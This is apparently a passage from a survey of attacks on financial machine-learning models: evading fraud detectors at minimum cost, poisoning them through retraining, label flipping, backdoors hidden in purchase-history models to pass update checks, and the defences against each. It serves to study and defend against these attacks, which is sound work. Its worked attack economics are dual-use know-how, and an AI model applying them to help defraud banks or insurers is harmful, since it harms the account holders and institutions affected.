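The defence is a version of adversarial training. The greedy search is too slow for this because it may need thousands of model outputs for a single record. Kireev and colleagues therefore replace it with projected gradient descent, the step-by-step search used on images, and measure the changes in money:

minimise over θ the maximum of L(f_θ(x′), y) over x′, subject to c̄(x, x′) ≤ ε

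- θ (theta) is the set of internal numbers that training adjusts.
- f_θ is the model with those numbers, and L is its loss.
- c̄ is a simplified cost that allows partial changes.

The training attack can make a device half Android and half iPhone for half the price of a full switch. After each step, it reduces the changes until their total cost is within the budget. The simplified cost is never higher than the real one, so the limit used in training covers every real attack within the budget. It also covers some impossible attacks, such as the half-and-half phone, which may reduce the model's accuracy more than necessary.

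To defend against profit-seeking attackers, the researchers replace the fixed ε with g(x) − τ, or zero if that is negative. With τ = $100, a bank trains its model against attacks costing up to $1,900 on a $2,000 payment and adds no protection for a $90 payment.

A simpler defence is to drop every input the attacker can change. This makes the model safe from these attacks, so adversarial training is worth using only if it keeps more accuracy than dropping the inputs does. The table shows how much accuracy is lost by dropping them, including on a third dataset, where the task is to detect automated Twitter accounts.

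| Dataset | Accuracy with all inputs | Without changeable inputs | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS card payments | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home Credit loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |
| Twitter accounts | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |

Dropping the inputs barely reduced the model's performance for Twitter, so the researchers didn't train a defence. For home loans, doing so removed most of the model's advantage over guessing.

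Training a model against a fixed attack budget worked when the attacker also had a fixed budget no larger than the one assumed. It was less reliable against attackers who looked for profit. It helped on card payments, but preparing for a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that dropping the inputs was better. It achieved little on home loans, where an attacker who could gain hundreds of thousands of dollars has good reason to spend more than the $4,000 assumed in training. A model trained with that budget sometimes let attackers earn more than a model without this defense did.

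Training against a profit target did better. On card payments, attackers could succeed only if they accepted a smaller profit than the target used in training. On home loans, training with τ = $1 million prepares the model only for attacks on loans above that amount, yet it reduced the attack success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy. Profit-based training also helped against attackers with fixed budgets, so Kireev and colleagues recommend it when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants.

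Their training method needs gradients, which gradient-boosted trees don't provide, so many banks couldn't apply it directly to their fraud models. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) cover tree-based fraud detection models and report that their defence reduces performance by less than 7% when nobody is attacking.

### Where the prices came from

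These results depend on how accurate the prices are. Kireev and colleagues took a few prices from illegal online markets and estimated the rest.

| Change | Assumed cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Device type | $0.10 | Easy to change with software |
| Email domain | $0.20 | Takes longer because someone has to register an address |
| Card type | $20 | Prices on US-based darknet markets |
| Phone number | $10 | Darknet prices for SIM cards |
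| Stated income, per extra dollar | $1 | Assumption |
| Temporary transfer of a car's ownership | $100 | Assumption |
| Forged diploma | $1,000 | Assumption |
| One round of credit piggybacking | $10,000 | Assumption |

In credit piggybacking, a borrower pays someone with a good credit record to share it. The researchers assume that each round moves the borrower's score halfway to the maximum of 1, so that

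cost = $10,000 × log₂((1 − old score) / (1 − new score))

Going from 0.5 to 0.75, or from 0.9 to 0.95, takes one round and costs $10,000. Going from 0.5 to 0.9375 takes three rounds and costs $30,000. The paper acknowledges that this isn't fully realistic, since credit agencies don't publish their formulas.

The assumption that adding $20,000 to a stated income costs an attacker $20,000 is probably wrong. If a $100 forged payslip has the same effect, the defender has overestimated the cost of the attack by a factor of 200.

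A defender doesn't need exact prices, because a low estimate is safe. A model that resists an attacker who can buy cards for $10 also resists one who has to pay $20. Overestimating prices is dangerous and has the same effect as underestimating the attacker's budget. Suppose a bank believes a stolen card costs $20 and trains its model for attackers who spend up to $10, so the training never includes a change of card. If the price falls to $8, thieves can afford to change cards, and the model hasn't been trained to resist that.

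Kireev and colleagues found that an attacker with a $1,000 budget made a high profit against a model trained for a $10 budget. They say the main limitation of their work is that it requires correct estimates of costs, budgets and gains. Setting every price very low also has a drawback, because the model then has to resist more attacks and may lose more accuracy.

Costs can also change as technology improves. Tan and colleagues include large language models among the tools that fraudsters might use to find weaknesses in a detector. If such a tool cut the cost of a disguise from $60 to $15, the break-even success rate for a $200 fraud would fall from 30% to 7.5%. Some frauds that had been too small to disguise would become worth the effort.

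### Making fakery unprofitable

Fraudsters seem to respond to prices. Tan and colleagues worked with a large online payment company, whose records showed that over 60% of fraudsters stopped buying new accounts when they became more expensive. This is one of the few pieces of field evidence for the cost-based view. The figure doesn't show whether those fraudsters gave up fraud altogether or found another method.

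Tan and colleagues use this behaviour in a detector called GAMER, which chooses at random which inputs to use. A fraudster who fakes an input gets nothing for it if the detector ignores that input. In a simplified version, faking an input costs $50, and the fraudster gains $200 if the detector uses it. If the detector uses it with probability q, the expected profit is

q × $200 − $50

Faking therefore pays only if q is above 0.25. An input that costs $150 to fake can be used up to 75% of the time before faking it pays. The full method treats the detector and the fraudster as players in a game and calculates the best probability of using each input. It tends to give higher probabilities to inputs that are hard to fake, such as a company's registered capital, than to easy ones, such as the amount of a transfer.

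GAMER combines this detector with an ordinary one and uses the agreement between them to judge whether someone has falsified a transaction. Tan and colleagues tested it on transactions from the payment company, including large-scale attacks that doubled the company's loss rate in January 2023. Over two months, GAMER's F1 score was 67.5% higher on average than that of standard defences. The F1 score combines the share of frauds a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. This is stronger evidence than a test on simulated attacks because the falsified transactions were real, but it comes from one company, and fraudsters hadn't yet had a chance to adapt to the new detector.

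### What it costs to learn about a model

The greedy search needs thousands of scores from the target model, and Kireev and colleagues assume the attacker gets them for free. In card fraud, each query is a payment attempt that may get the card blocked. Lunghi and colleagues note that stealing or cloning a card costs money and that automatic checks limit how fast a thief can use it.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, count this cost as

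cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

- Q_total is the total number of queries.
- c₀ is the basic cost of a query.
- Q_flagged is the number of queries the system rejects as harmful.
- c_flagged is the extra cost of a rejection, such as losing an account.

In a study of image classifiers, at least half of the queries in standard black-box attacks were rejected. RayS, the attack that needed the fewest queries, typically used 328 to alter one image, and 244 of those were rejected. If a card-fraud attack had as many rejections, and each one cost the thief a $20 card, disguising a single payment would cost $4,880. Payment models have far fewer changeable inputs than images, so the real cost could be much lower.

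An attacker can reduce rejections by making more queries that are likely to pass. Suppose a thief wants to find the largest payment a bank will approve, up to $1,000. Starting at $500 and halving the remaining range each time takes about ten payments to get within a dollar, and the bank declines around half of them. Starting at $50 and adding $50 each time takes up to 20 payments and finds the limit only to within $50, but the bank declines at most one. Debenedetti and colleagues used this principle to reduce rejections by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some of their attacks needed hundreds of times as many accepted queries, so they would be worthwhile only if a rejection cost roughly 1,000 times as much as an ordinary query.

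The trade-off is different for a card thief, because the thief makes money from each approved payment while learning from it. But twenty payments on one card might themselves raise the fraud score.

### Learning while stealing

*FRAUD-RLA* is designed for this situation. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. For each payment, the program reads the known inputs, sets the ones it controls, and receives a reward of 1 if the detector approves the payment and 0 if it doesn't. It has to balance trying new kinds of payment (exploration) against repeating kinds that have worked (exploitation). It needs no earlier data and no access to the card's history.

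The researchers compared it with mimicry, which copies the statistics of genuine payments and needs a sample of them. They used three datasets: payments from a simulator, about 250,000 real European card payments, and artificial clusters of points that don't represent payments. For the first two datasets, the table shows the share of frauds approved, averaged over all attempts so far. In the simulated data, the attacker can't see the card and shop histories. In the real data, the attacker controls a quarter of the inputs and can't see half of them.

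| Data and detector | First 300 frauds | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated, neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Real, random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| Real, neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

The type of detector mattered more than the attacker's experience. The program did well against the neural networks almost at once, but it barely improved in 4,000 attempts against the random forest on simulated data. That forest already missed 18% of ordinary frauds.

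These success rates can be turned into money. If every declined payment costs a $20 card, each approved payment costs the thief

$20 × (1 − s) / s

in lost cards. Over the first 300 frauds in the simulated data, this comes to about $63 against the random forest and $5 against the neural network. Without any learning, at the forest's ordinary miss rate of 18%, it would be about $91. The attack therefore makes fraud cheaper against the forest, but a thief would still need to steal more than $63 per approved payment to profit.

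*FRAUD-RLA* doesn't report profits, and its reward is the same for a $1 payment as for a $1,000 one. An attacker trained on that reward might settle on payments too small to be worth making. Lunghi and colleagues describe an earlier attack by El-Awady designed to maximize revenue from a set of stolen cards, which is closer to what a thief wants.

The results on real payments need particular caution. The dataset's publishers had converted most of the original fields into mathematical mixtures to protect privacy. The researchers chose at random which mixtures the attacker could control, but no thief could set them directly. The researchers also kept the detector fixed for all 4,000 frauds, although they expect detector updates to break some of the patterns an attacker has learned.

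### Reducing the number of queries

Attackers can also use fewer queries by changing only the most useful inputs. Pandey, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Financial Models*, trained a neural network to pick a small set of inputs that an attacker can change to fool a fraud detector. According to Zeng and colleagues, the network favours inputs of moderate importance, which affect the decision but attract less scrutiny than the most important ones. Two standard black-box attacks needed about 75% fewer queries on two card-fraud datasets and took half the time when they changed only these inputs.

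Cutting the number of payment attempts by 75% may still leave an attack too expensive for a single fraud. An attack that needed 1,000 attempts would then need 250. If the bank declines half of those and each decline costs the thief a $20 card, the thief spends $2,500. The successful attempts would bring in some money, but the thief is using them to find the detector's boundary rather than to profit from each one.

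The economics improve if the thief can use the same knowledge again. *Evolutionary Adversarial Attacks on Payment Systems* (2021) presents a black-box attack that learns from its earlier successes and needs far fewer queries than several standard methods. If learning costs K and each later fraud brings in g − c, the total profit after n frauds is

n × (g − c) − K

The thief spends $2,500 on learning and earns $180 per fraud, so breaks even on the 14th fraud. A disguise that works only once recovers little of that spending, and the bank can protect itself by making sure no disguise works 14 times. Organised groups have an advantage over lone thieves because they can share what they learn across many cards.

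### When the person changing the input is a customer

Research on strategic classification also covers people who change a model's inputs at a cost to themselves. Hardt and colleagues introduced it under that name in 2016. Kireev and colleagues say it differs from their own approach in two ways. Researchers in that field don't treat these people as adversaries, and they usually assign everyone the same gain, +1 for a favourable decision and −1 for an unfavourable one.

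If all applicants gain equally from approval, someone seeking a $2,000 loan would pay as much to get approved as someone seeking a $200,000 loan. This assumption simplifies the mathematics but removes the difference in profit that made a fixed budget protect the wrong payments. It fits better when the people affected want roughly the same thing, such as approval for one standard credit card.

The aims also differ, because a bank wants to stop every stolen-card payment, while a lender wants to approve people who will repay, including some who have taken trouble to improve their applications. Suppose a lender wants customers with a true score of at least 600, and anyone can add up to 40 points for less than the loan is worth to them. The lender could raise its cut-off to 640. An applicant with a true score of 590 could then reach only 630 and would be refused. An applicant with a true score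 of 610 could still get the loan, but would have to pay for 30 extra points despite already meeting the lender's real standard of 600.

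## How retraining both removes and creates weaknesses

A stolen-card payment disguised to get past a bank's fraud detector today may fail next month, because the bank may have retrained the detector on newer payments. Retraining means updating a deployed model on newly collected data, periodically or continuously. It can remove a weakness before an attacker profits from it, but it can also create one, because the new data include whatever attackers have done since the last update.

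### Why and how firms retrain

Financial models go out of date. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In virtual drift, the mix of payments changes, but the probability that a payment with given features is fraudulent stays the same. For example, customers might make more payments abroad in August than in May, with no change in how risky those payments are. In real drift, that probability changes, perhaps because thieves have started buying gift cards at a chain of shops that used to see little fraud. A model trained before the change gives those purchases too low a fraud score until the bank retrains it.

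A bank can train a new model from scratch on its stored data, or adjust the existing model using only the latest data. Training from scratch is slower and takes more computing, but it lets the bank correct old labels first. With an incremental update, a wrong label the model has already learned from continues to affect it until later data outweigh it.

The bank also has to decide how much the past should count. A sliding window drops every payment older than a cut-off date. The alternative is to keep old payments and give them less weight. Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, weight each payment by

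e^(−t/k)

where t is the payment's age and k is half a year. A payment from six months ago then counts 37% as much as one made today, and a payment from a year ago counts 14% as much.

### Labels that arrive late or never

The owner of a price predictor soon learns whether a prediction was right by checking the market price, while a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay. The delay in fraud detection falls between these, and it matters because a bank normally treats a payment as legitimate until somebody reports it.

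*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how long a real system took to block compromised cards. It blocked 1% within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. If a bank retrained its model every night on that day's payments, at least 70% of the cards that thieves began using that day would still be active, and their fraudulent payments would be labeled legitimate in the training data.

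Some transactions are never labeled. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that customers may not read their statements and that investigators have time to check only a few alerts. Checking more alerts would only partly help, because the current model generates them, so investigators seldom look at payments that evaded detection.

### Why the new data differ from the old

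Drift happens without anyone trying to fool the model, but fraudsters also adapt. If the bank starts declining gift-card purchases, they may evade the model by switching to electronics. Once victims report those purchases, the next model can learn the new pattern. A poisoning attack targets the next model from the start, as when a fraud ring makes payments between its own accounts to influence its training data.

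A model can also change the data it later learns from, without any attacker. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), whom Zeng and colleagues cite, call this performative prediction. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss on data from a fixed source. In performative prediction, the data depend on the model in use, so the problem becomes

minimise the average of L(z; θ) over θ, where the records z come from D(θ)

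D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when the firm uses the model with parameters θ.

Suppose a lender charges higher interest when it forecasts more defaults, and the higher interest pushes some borrowers into default. The actual default rate is 4% plus half the forecast. A forecast of 4% leads to a default rate of 6%. The lender retrains and forecasts 6%, which leads to 7%, then 7.5%, and the rate eventually settles at 8%. The forecast is now accurate, but half of the defaults are caused by the higher interest the lender charges because of that forecast. If the default rate rose by more than one point for each point of forecast, retraining would never settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model.

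Fraud detectors have a similar problem because a bank that declines a payment often never finds out whether it was genuine. If the bank declines every payment from one shop, it gets no new evidence about that shop, whose fraud score may stay high long after the thieves have left.

The bank may struggle to tell whether a steady rise in undisputed night-time payments to new merchants comes from customers changing their habits or from a fraud ring preparing an attack.

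### How retraining makes an attack expire

The thief in the earlier example spends $2,500 learning a disguise and earns $180 from each fraud, so he or she breaks even on the 14th fraud. Suppose the thief commits five frauds a week and the first victim complains after ten days. If the bank retrains weekly, the new model could arrive as late as day 17. By then the thief has committed about 12 frauds and is $340 short of breaking even. If the bank retrains monthly, the new model could arrive as late as day 40, after about 28 frauds and a profit of $2,540. This optimistically assumes that the new model can recognise the disguise from a handful of reported cases.

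Retraining also makes the detector harder for attackers to study. Lunghi and colleagues note that researchers commonly assume attackers can work fast enough that changes in the model don't matter. Card fraudsters have few cards and get delayed feedback, so they may still be testing the detector when it changes.

Retraining can make an old attack work again. A detector trained only on the last three months of data may no longer recognise a kind of fraud that thieves abandoned four months ago.

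### How an undetected fraud misleads the next model

An unreported fraudulent payment can affect later decisions in two ways. First, the bank's software adds it to the customer's history, which can immediately change the model's inputs, such as the average amount or whether the payee is new, without any retraining. Second, at the next update, the payment enters the training data labelled "legitimate", and training adjusts the model to accept payments like it.

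A simple rule shows how the first effect builds up. Suppose a bank allows payments of up to twice an account's average payment, and recalculates the average in rounds:

new average = 0.8 × old average + 0.2 × average of the new payments

The account starts with an average payment of $500 and a limit of twice that, $1,000. If the average is A and a thief always pays exactly the limit, the new average is 0.8A + 0.2 × 2A = 1.2A. The limit therefore rises by 20% a round and passes $5,000 after nine rounds.

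| Round | No cap on growth | Growth capped at 5% a round | No cap, but the customer makes half the payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 3 | $1,728 | $1,158 | $1,300 |
| 6 | $2,986 | $1,340 | $1,600 |
| 9 | $5,160 | $1,551 | $1,900 |
| Rounds needed to pass $5,000 | 9 | 33 | 41 |

The last column assumes that the real customer keeps making $500 payments, one for each payment the fraudster makes. The limit then rises by a fixed $100 a round instead of a fixed percentage. An account that only the fraudster uses is therefore much easier to manipulate than a busy customer's.

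A thief can poison the limit without planning to, because taking as much as the bank allows each week has the same effect whether or not the thief has worked out the formula. With one payment a round, the thief takes about $20,800 in nine rounds without the cap and $11,000 with it.

### Whether volume protects a bank

Lunghi and colleagues argue that poisoning a fraud detector is extremely hard, even for many fraudsters working together, because production systems process so many transactions. A bank that handles a million payments a day and trains on 90 days of them has 90 million training records. A fraud ring would have to get 900,000 payments accepted to control 1% of those records.

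The same paper says that retraining may weaken this protection, because recent data can influence the new model disproportionately. The latest week makes up about 1% of the training data when two years of payments are weighted equally, and about 4% under the weighting that Paladini and colleagues use. A ring could then get the same influence with a quarter as many payments, but at this bank, controlling 1% of the two-year total would still take more than a million payments.

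An attacker who wants to steal from one customer can succeed with less than 1% of the bank's records. If ten of the customer's 100 recorded payments are fraudulent, they make up a tenth of the history the bank uses to calculate what is normal for that customer, but have almost no effect on how the model treats anyone else. Lunghi and colleagues' argument is therefore strong for attacks that try to shift the whole model, but weak for those that only try to change what the bank expects from a few accounts.

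### A two-month attack on real bank transfers

Paladini and colleagues tested the second kind of attack on about 476,000 transfers from an Italian bank, made between October 2014 and February 2015. Nearly all the frauds in the data were artificial, because the bank's records contained few real ones. The researchers trained six fraud detectors on the earlier part of the data and simulated attacks on the last two months, retraining each detector every week or every two weeks.

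The attacker has infected 30 customers' devices and can see their past transfers and make new ones in their names, choosing the number, timing and amounts. The bank assigns the labels, and the attacker can't change them.

Each round has three steps:

1. The attacker studies a victim's habits and drafts a transfer with a typical time and amount.
2. A surrogate model, trained on the same bank's data from 2012 and 2013, scores the draft. If the score is too high, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again, and gives up if the amount becomes too small to be worthwhile.
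3. The attacker submits what is left. If the detector accepts a transfer, the bank stores it as legitimate and later trains on it. If the detector flags one, the bank freezes the account and the attacker loses that victim.

In the next round, the attacker tries larger amounts. A greedy attacker raises them quickly and a conservative one slowly.

In the black-box tests, the surrogate rejected about nine drafts in ten, and the detectors accepted between 49% and 83% of the transfers the attacker submitted. The bank eventually protected 54% to 91% of the victims, often too late to prevent large losses. The table shows the average total stolen from the 30 victims, in thousands of euros, when the bank retrained every two weeks. The white-box attacker has an exact copy of the detector, and the defence is a form of adversarial training.

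| Detector | Black-box | Black-box, with defence | White-box | White-box, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 55 | 4 | 294 | 89 |
| Random forest plus anomaly detector | 53 | 49 | 274 | 207 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 187 | 1 | 424 | 102 |
| Logistic regression | 256 | 63 | 673 | 295 |
| Neural network | 267 | 114 | 502 | 326 |
| Support vector machine (another linear model) | 291 | 25 | 920 | 247 |

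The attacker needed very few transfers. Without the defence, an attacker with limited knowledge got about 55 to 114 fraudulent transfers per attack past the detectors, or 0.01% to 0.02% of the bank's records. This fits the arithmetic above, since the attacker concentrated on 30 people.

It is less clear how much of the theft resulted from poisoning. In the black-box tests, the average weekly amount stolen rose by 21% to 128%, but the attacker had planned to raise the amounts anyway. Accepted transfers also changed the victims' histories, which would have happened even without retraining. Paladini and colleagues didn't test the attack against a detector that was never retrained, so their results don't separate these effects. They found no substantial difference between weekly and two-weekly retraining, except in the white-box attack on the neural network, where weekly retraining nearly doubled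 the losses. The changed histories probably mattered more than the changed model, because only about 100 transfers among hundreds of thousands were mislabelled.

Slower attacks generally didn't steal more money. In the black-box tests against the random forest, the greedy attacker took €65,000 and the conservative one took €42,000. A slow attack might do better over a year, but few fraudsters can count on keeping access to a victim's account for that long.

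The simulation also favours the attacker because customers never complain, so the bank protects a victim only when its detector flags a transfer. The greedy black-box attack on the support vector machine took about €11,700 per victim in two months, which many people would notice. If they complained, the bank would stop the thefts and correct the labels, and the next model would learn to recognise the fraud from the stolen transfers. However, the detectors wrongly flagged an unusually high share of legitimate transfers, 4% to 9%. A bank that found this intolerable would use a less sensitive detector, which would be easier to attack.

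### Who could actually change the labels

Most research on poisoning gives the attacker more access than a customer has. The standard problem has two levels:

choose P to maximise the loss of f_θ* on the cases the attacker cares about, where θ* minimises the training loss on D and P together

- D is the clean training data.
- P is the data the attacker adds or changes.
- θ* is the set of parameters that training produces from both.

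Poisoning is a much harder problem than evasion because the attacker has to predict how training will respond to each possible choice of P. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes only the labels of the training data. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) traces this research to Biggio and colleagues, who showed in 2012 that flipping a few labels could severely damage a support vector machine.

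*Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues, 2022) describes a label-flipping attack on a small neural network that predicts Google's share price. The network uses 30 days of price changes to choose between buying and selling, based on where it expects the price to be 14 days later. The attacker swaps the "buy" and "sell" labels on the training examples that would have been least profitable to trade. According to Zeng and colleagues, flipping 10% of the labels increased losses by more than 130%.

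Those labels come from Google's share price, which is public. Another trader could change them only by moving the price of one of the world's largest companies on many separate days. Gallagher and colleagues assume an attacker with access to the training data, such as an employee or an intruder. The firm could detect the tampering by recalculating the labels from a second price source.

Insurance fraud labels are easier to corrupt because they depend on people's judgements. Zeng and colleagues report an experiment by Kure and colleagues (2025) in which flipping 5% of labels at random cut the share of fraudulent claims that a detector caught from 88% to 47%. The attack swaps labels between pairs of fraudulent and honest claims, which may explain why so few changes did so much damage. Among 10,000 hypothetical claims, 1,000 of them fraudulent, changing 5% of the labels this way would mark 250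 frauds as honest, a quarter of the total. A claims handler or someone with access to the insurer's systems could make these changes. A policyholder can affect only the labels on their own claims, by committing fraud that goes undetected.

Someone who supplies or trains a model can also plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain marker appears in the input. In *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2024) put backdoors into models that read a client's purchase history. In the basic version, they added a purchase from a rarely used merchant category to 10% of the training histories and reversed their labels. A client could then trigger the backdoor with one purchase in that category, but installing it required access to the training process.

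### Attacks that build up over several updates

In a gradual attack, each update shifts the model slightly, and the owner may not notice until the changes have added up. Zhan, Zhang and Zhou (2024) demonstrate this in *Effectiveness Evaluation of Black-Box Data Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Models*, using a small neural network that separates two groups of invented points, each described by two numbers. They trained the network on 100 points, then repeatedly added five malicious ones and updated it on those five. They report an attack result of 0% after one update, 0.21% after five, 0.73% after ten and 30% after 15.

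The jump between the tenth and fifteenth updates is worrying, since an owner watching overall accuracy might have seen almost no change for ten rounds. But Zhan and colleagues don't define the percentage, which seems to be the share of cases that the attack caused the network to misclassify. By the end, the attacker had added 75 points to the original 100 and no genuine data had arrived between updates, whereas a bank would receive thousands of genuine payments for every malicious one. Zeng and colleagues say the method carries over to credit-default and fraud models, but the experiment used no financial data.

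More recent work concentrates on federated learning, where several institutions train a shared model without pooling their customers' data. Each institution calculates changes to the model from its own records and sends only those changes to a central server, which combines them. The server can't inspect the records behind the changes. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2025 attack by Xie and colleagues in which dishonest participants push the model in the same direction in every round, so that their changes add up instead of cancelling out. The attacker would have to be a participating bank or an intruder in one, because a cardholder can't send changes to the server.

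Experiments that attack financial models through ordinary transactions over many model updates still seem to be rare. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists gradual poisoning over several learning cycles as a subject for future research, with fraud detection and stock prediction as possible targets. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) includes impractical threat models among the field's open problems.

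### Defences and how much they slow adaptation

A bank can wait before retraining its model on new payments. On the card data above, waiting ten days would let most labels arrive and keep most undetected frauds out of the training set. But the model would always be at least ten days behind, and a new kind of fraud could spread in the meantime. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* describes a compromise in which the detector learns quickly from the few alerts that investigators have checked and later from customers' reports. Waiting doesn't help when there is no victim to report the fraud, as with payments between a fraud ring's own accounts.

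The bank could fill some of that gap with trusted labels by having investigators check a random sample of payments, including ones the model classifies as safe. Checking 0.1% of a million daily payments at five minutes each would take about 83 hours of work a day, or roughly ten full-time investigators. The sample would give a good estimate of the model's overall performance, but it would probably miss a targeted attack. If a ring made 100 bad payments, the sample would have about a 10% chance of including at least one.

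Limits on updates, such as the 5% cap in the example above, slow down both attackers and honest customers. A customer whose spending has risen, and who keeps paying up to the limit, would need 15 rounds to double a $1,000 limit with the cap, compared with four without it. A bank could reduce this delay by lifting the cap when the customer confirms the change in person.

A bank can also filter suspicious records out of the training data, but fraudsters who imitate their victims don't produce suspicious-looking records. Paladini and colleagues tried two anomaly detectors, which look for records unlike the rest, and neither helped consistently. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) studies models that predict a number instead of a class. Its attacker balances damage against the risk of detection, because a victim who discovers the attack may discard the whole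 training set. These attacks got past existing defences, and in some cases the model was less accurate with a defence than without one. The paper's own filter, BayesClean, which accounts for the model's uncertainty when rejecting records, reduced the damage.

The defence in the table above adds artificial frauds to the training data. Paladini and colleagues take genuine transfers and keep the amount and time, which an attacker can imitate. They change details that an attacker can't easily copy, such as the payee's account and the IP address. They keep the altered transfers that fool the detector, label them as fraud and train again. The defence stopped most attacks at the first attempt, before any bad record reached the training data. It worked less well once the attacker had got a transfer accepted. It also helped little when the detector combined a random forest with an anomaly detector,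 and in one test it raised losses by 32%.

False alarms rose by 13% to 83%, which means 67 to 414 more per 10,000 genuine transfers for a detector that already flags 500. Paladini and colleagues also designed the artificial frauds with this type of attack in mind. They did not test against attackers who adapt to the defence, leaving that for future work.

Before deploying an update, a bank can run the old and new models on the same past cases and investigate if their answers differ too much. This should catch a crude attack, but a strict threshold would also delay updates that respond to real changes in fraud. Ermilova and colleagues built their backdoors to pass such a check. One version changes only the numbers that represent two rare merchant categories, so the model behaves almost exactly as before on ordinary histories. In one set of tests, the backdoor's marker produced the attacker's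 answer 82% to 86% of the time when the task was to predict marital status, but 41% to 67% of the time when it was to predict which clients would leave, not far from the 50% expected by chance.

If poisoning gets through, the bank can roll back to an earlier version of the model, but it then loses everything the model has learned since, and disguises that had stopped working may work again. The bank also has to know when the poisoning started, which is hard to establish if each update changed the model only slightly. Rolling back the model doesn't correct the customers' histories. In the example with the rising limit, the account would keep its $5,160 limit under the old model unless the bank removed the thief's payments and recalculated the average.

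## How automated execution turns a model error into a loss

Automated execution means trading, paying or lending based on a model's output without a person approving each action. This leaves little time to catch a mistake before money moves. A bank that discovers a poisoned fraud detector can switch back to the old version in minutes, but it may never recover the payments that the poisoned one released. In a market, trades based on a mistaken output can also cause errors in other firms' models.

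### From a wrong number to other firms' models

Suppose a trading program buys 100 shares at $50 whenever its price predictor puts the chance of a rise above 0.55. The predictor would output 0.52 without interference, but an attacker raises the output to 0.56. The program buys, so the firm holds $5,000 of shares, and a five-cent fall in the price costs it $5. The purchase also removes 100 shares from the sell side of the order book. Other firms' predictors use the order book as an input, so some may forecast a rise and cause those firms' trading programs to buy as well.

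One such error hardly matters, but if the program repeats it every ten seconds for a full trading day of six and a half hours, it makes 2,340 purchases and ends up with $11.7 million of shares. A 1% fall in the share price then costs $117,000. With a position limit of 5,000 shares, the buying stops after about eight minutes and the same fall costs $2,500.

Zeng and colleagues argue that chains like this are typical of financial AI, because a model's output can trigger further automatic steps, such as blocking a payment or rebalancing a portfolio, and later return as an input. They infer this from how firms connect their systems and don't measure how often small errors grow. How much an error grows depends on how fast the program acts, how large its orders are, how many firms' models make the same mistake, and whether the first trades move the price enough to prompt more.

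### Speed without an attacker: Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because of a faulty software installation. No attacker or machine-learning model was involved. According to a 2013 settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight's technicians had installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers. The software reused a switch that had once activated a function Knight no longer used, and the eighth server still contained that function. When the switch came on, that server kept sending orders to the market even after it had filled the customers' requests.

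While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made over four million trades in 154 stocks. The trades averaged only about 100 shares, so the damage came from how many there were and how fast Knight made them. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold short $3.15 billion of shares, which it didn't own and would have to buy back.

Human monitoring did little to help. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff guessed wrong about the cause and removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This made those servers run the old function too, adding to losses of roughly $10 million a minute.

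### How far many small orders move a price

Price impact is the change in price that a trade causes. For a large order that a trader splits into many smaller ones, the average impact follows a square-root law:

price change = c × σ × √(Q / V)

- Q is the total size of the order.
- V is the amount of the share that normally trades in a day.
- σ (sigma) is the share's daily volatility, the typical size of its price change over a day.
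- c is a constant, usually not far from 1.

Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the law on almost eight years of records covering every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They estimated the exponent separately for 2,299 sets of stock data. The average was 0.489, and their simulations suggest that the small difference from 0.5, the exponent of a square root, comes from limited sample sizes.

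In Wang and Saxena's simulated trading, one false post could make an agent trade about $16,000 of shares. The table applies the law to groups of such agents, assuming that they all trade in the same direction, daily volatility is 2%, daily volume is $1 billion, and c = 1.

| Agents | Total traded | Share of daily volume | Price change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16,000 | 0.0016% | 0.008% |
| 100 | $1.6 million | 0.16% | 0.08% |
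| 1,000 | $16 million | 1.6% | 0.25% |
| 5,000 | $80 million | 8% | 0.57% |

The calculation treats the orders of 1,000 agents as a single large order. If their separate impacts added up, the price would move by 8% instead of 0.25%. *Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) compared these two ways of combining orders, using 7.7 million orders from institutional investors in US shares. Adding up the orders first and then taking the square root fitted the data best, so the market reacts to the net amount traded, not the number of traders. If 700 agents bought and 300 sold, the net purchase would be $6.4 million and the price would rise by about 0.16%. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) supports the same treatment. It scrambled the identities of traders in Tokyo data, and the artificial orders assembled from unrelated trades still obeyed the law.

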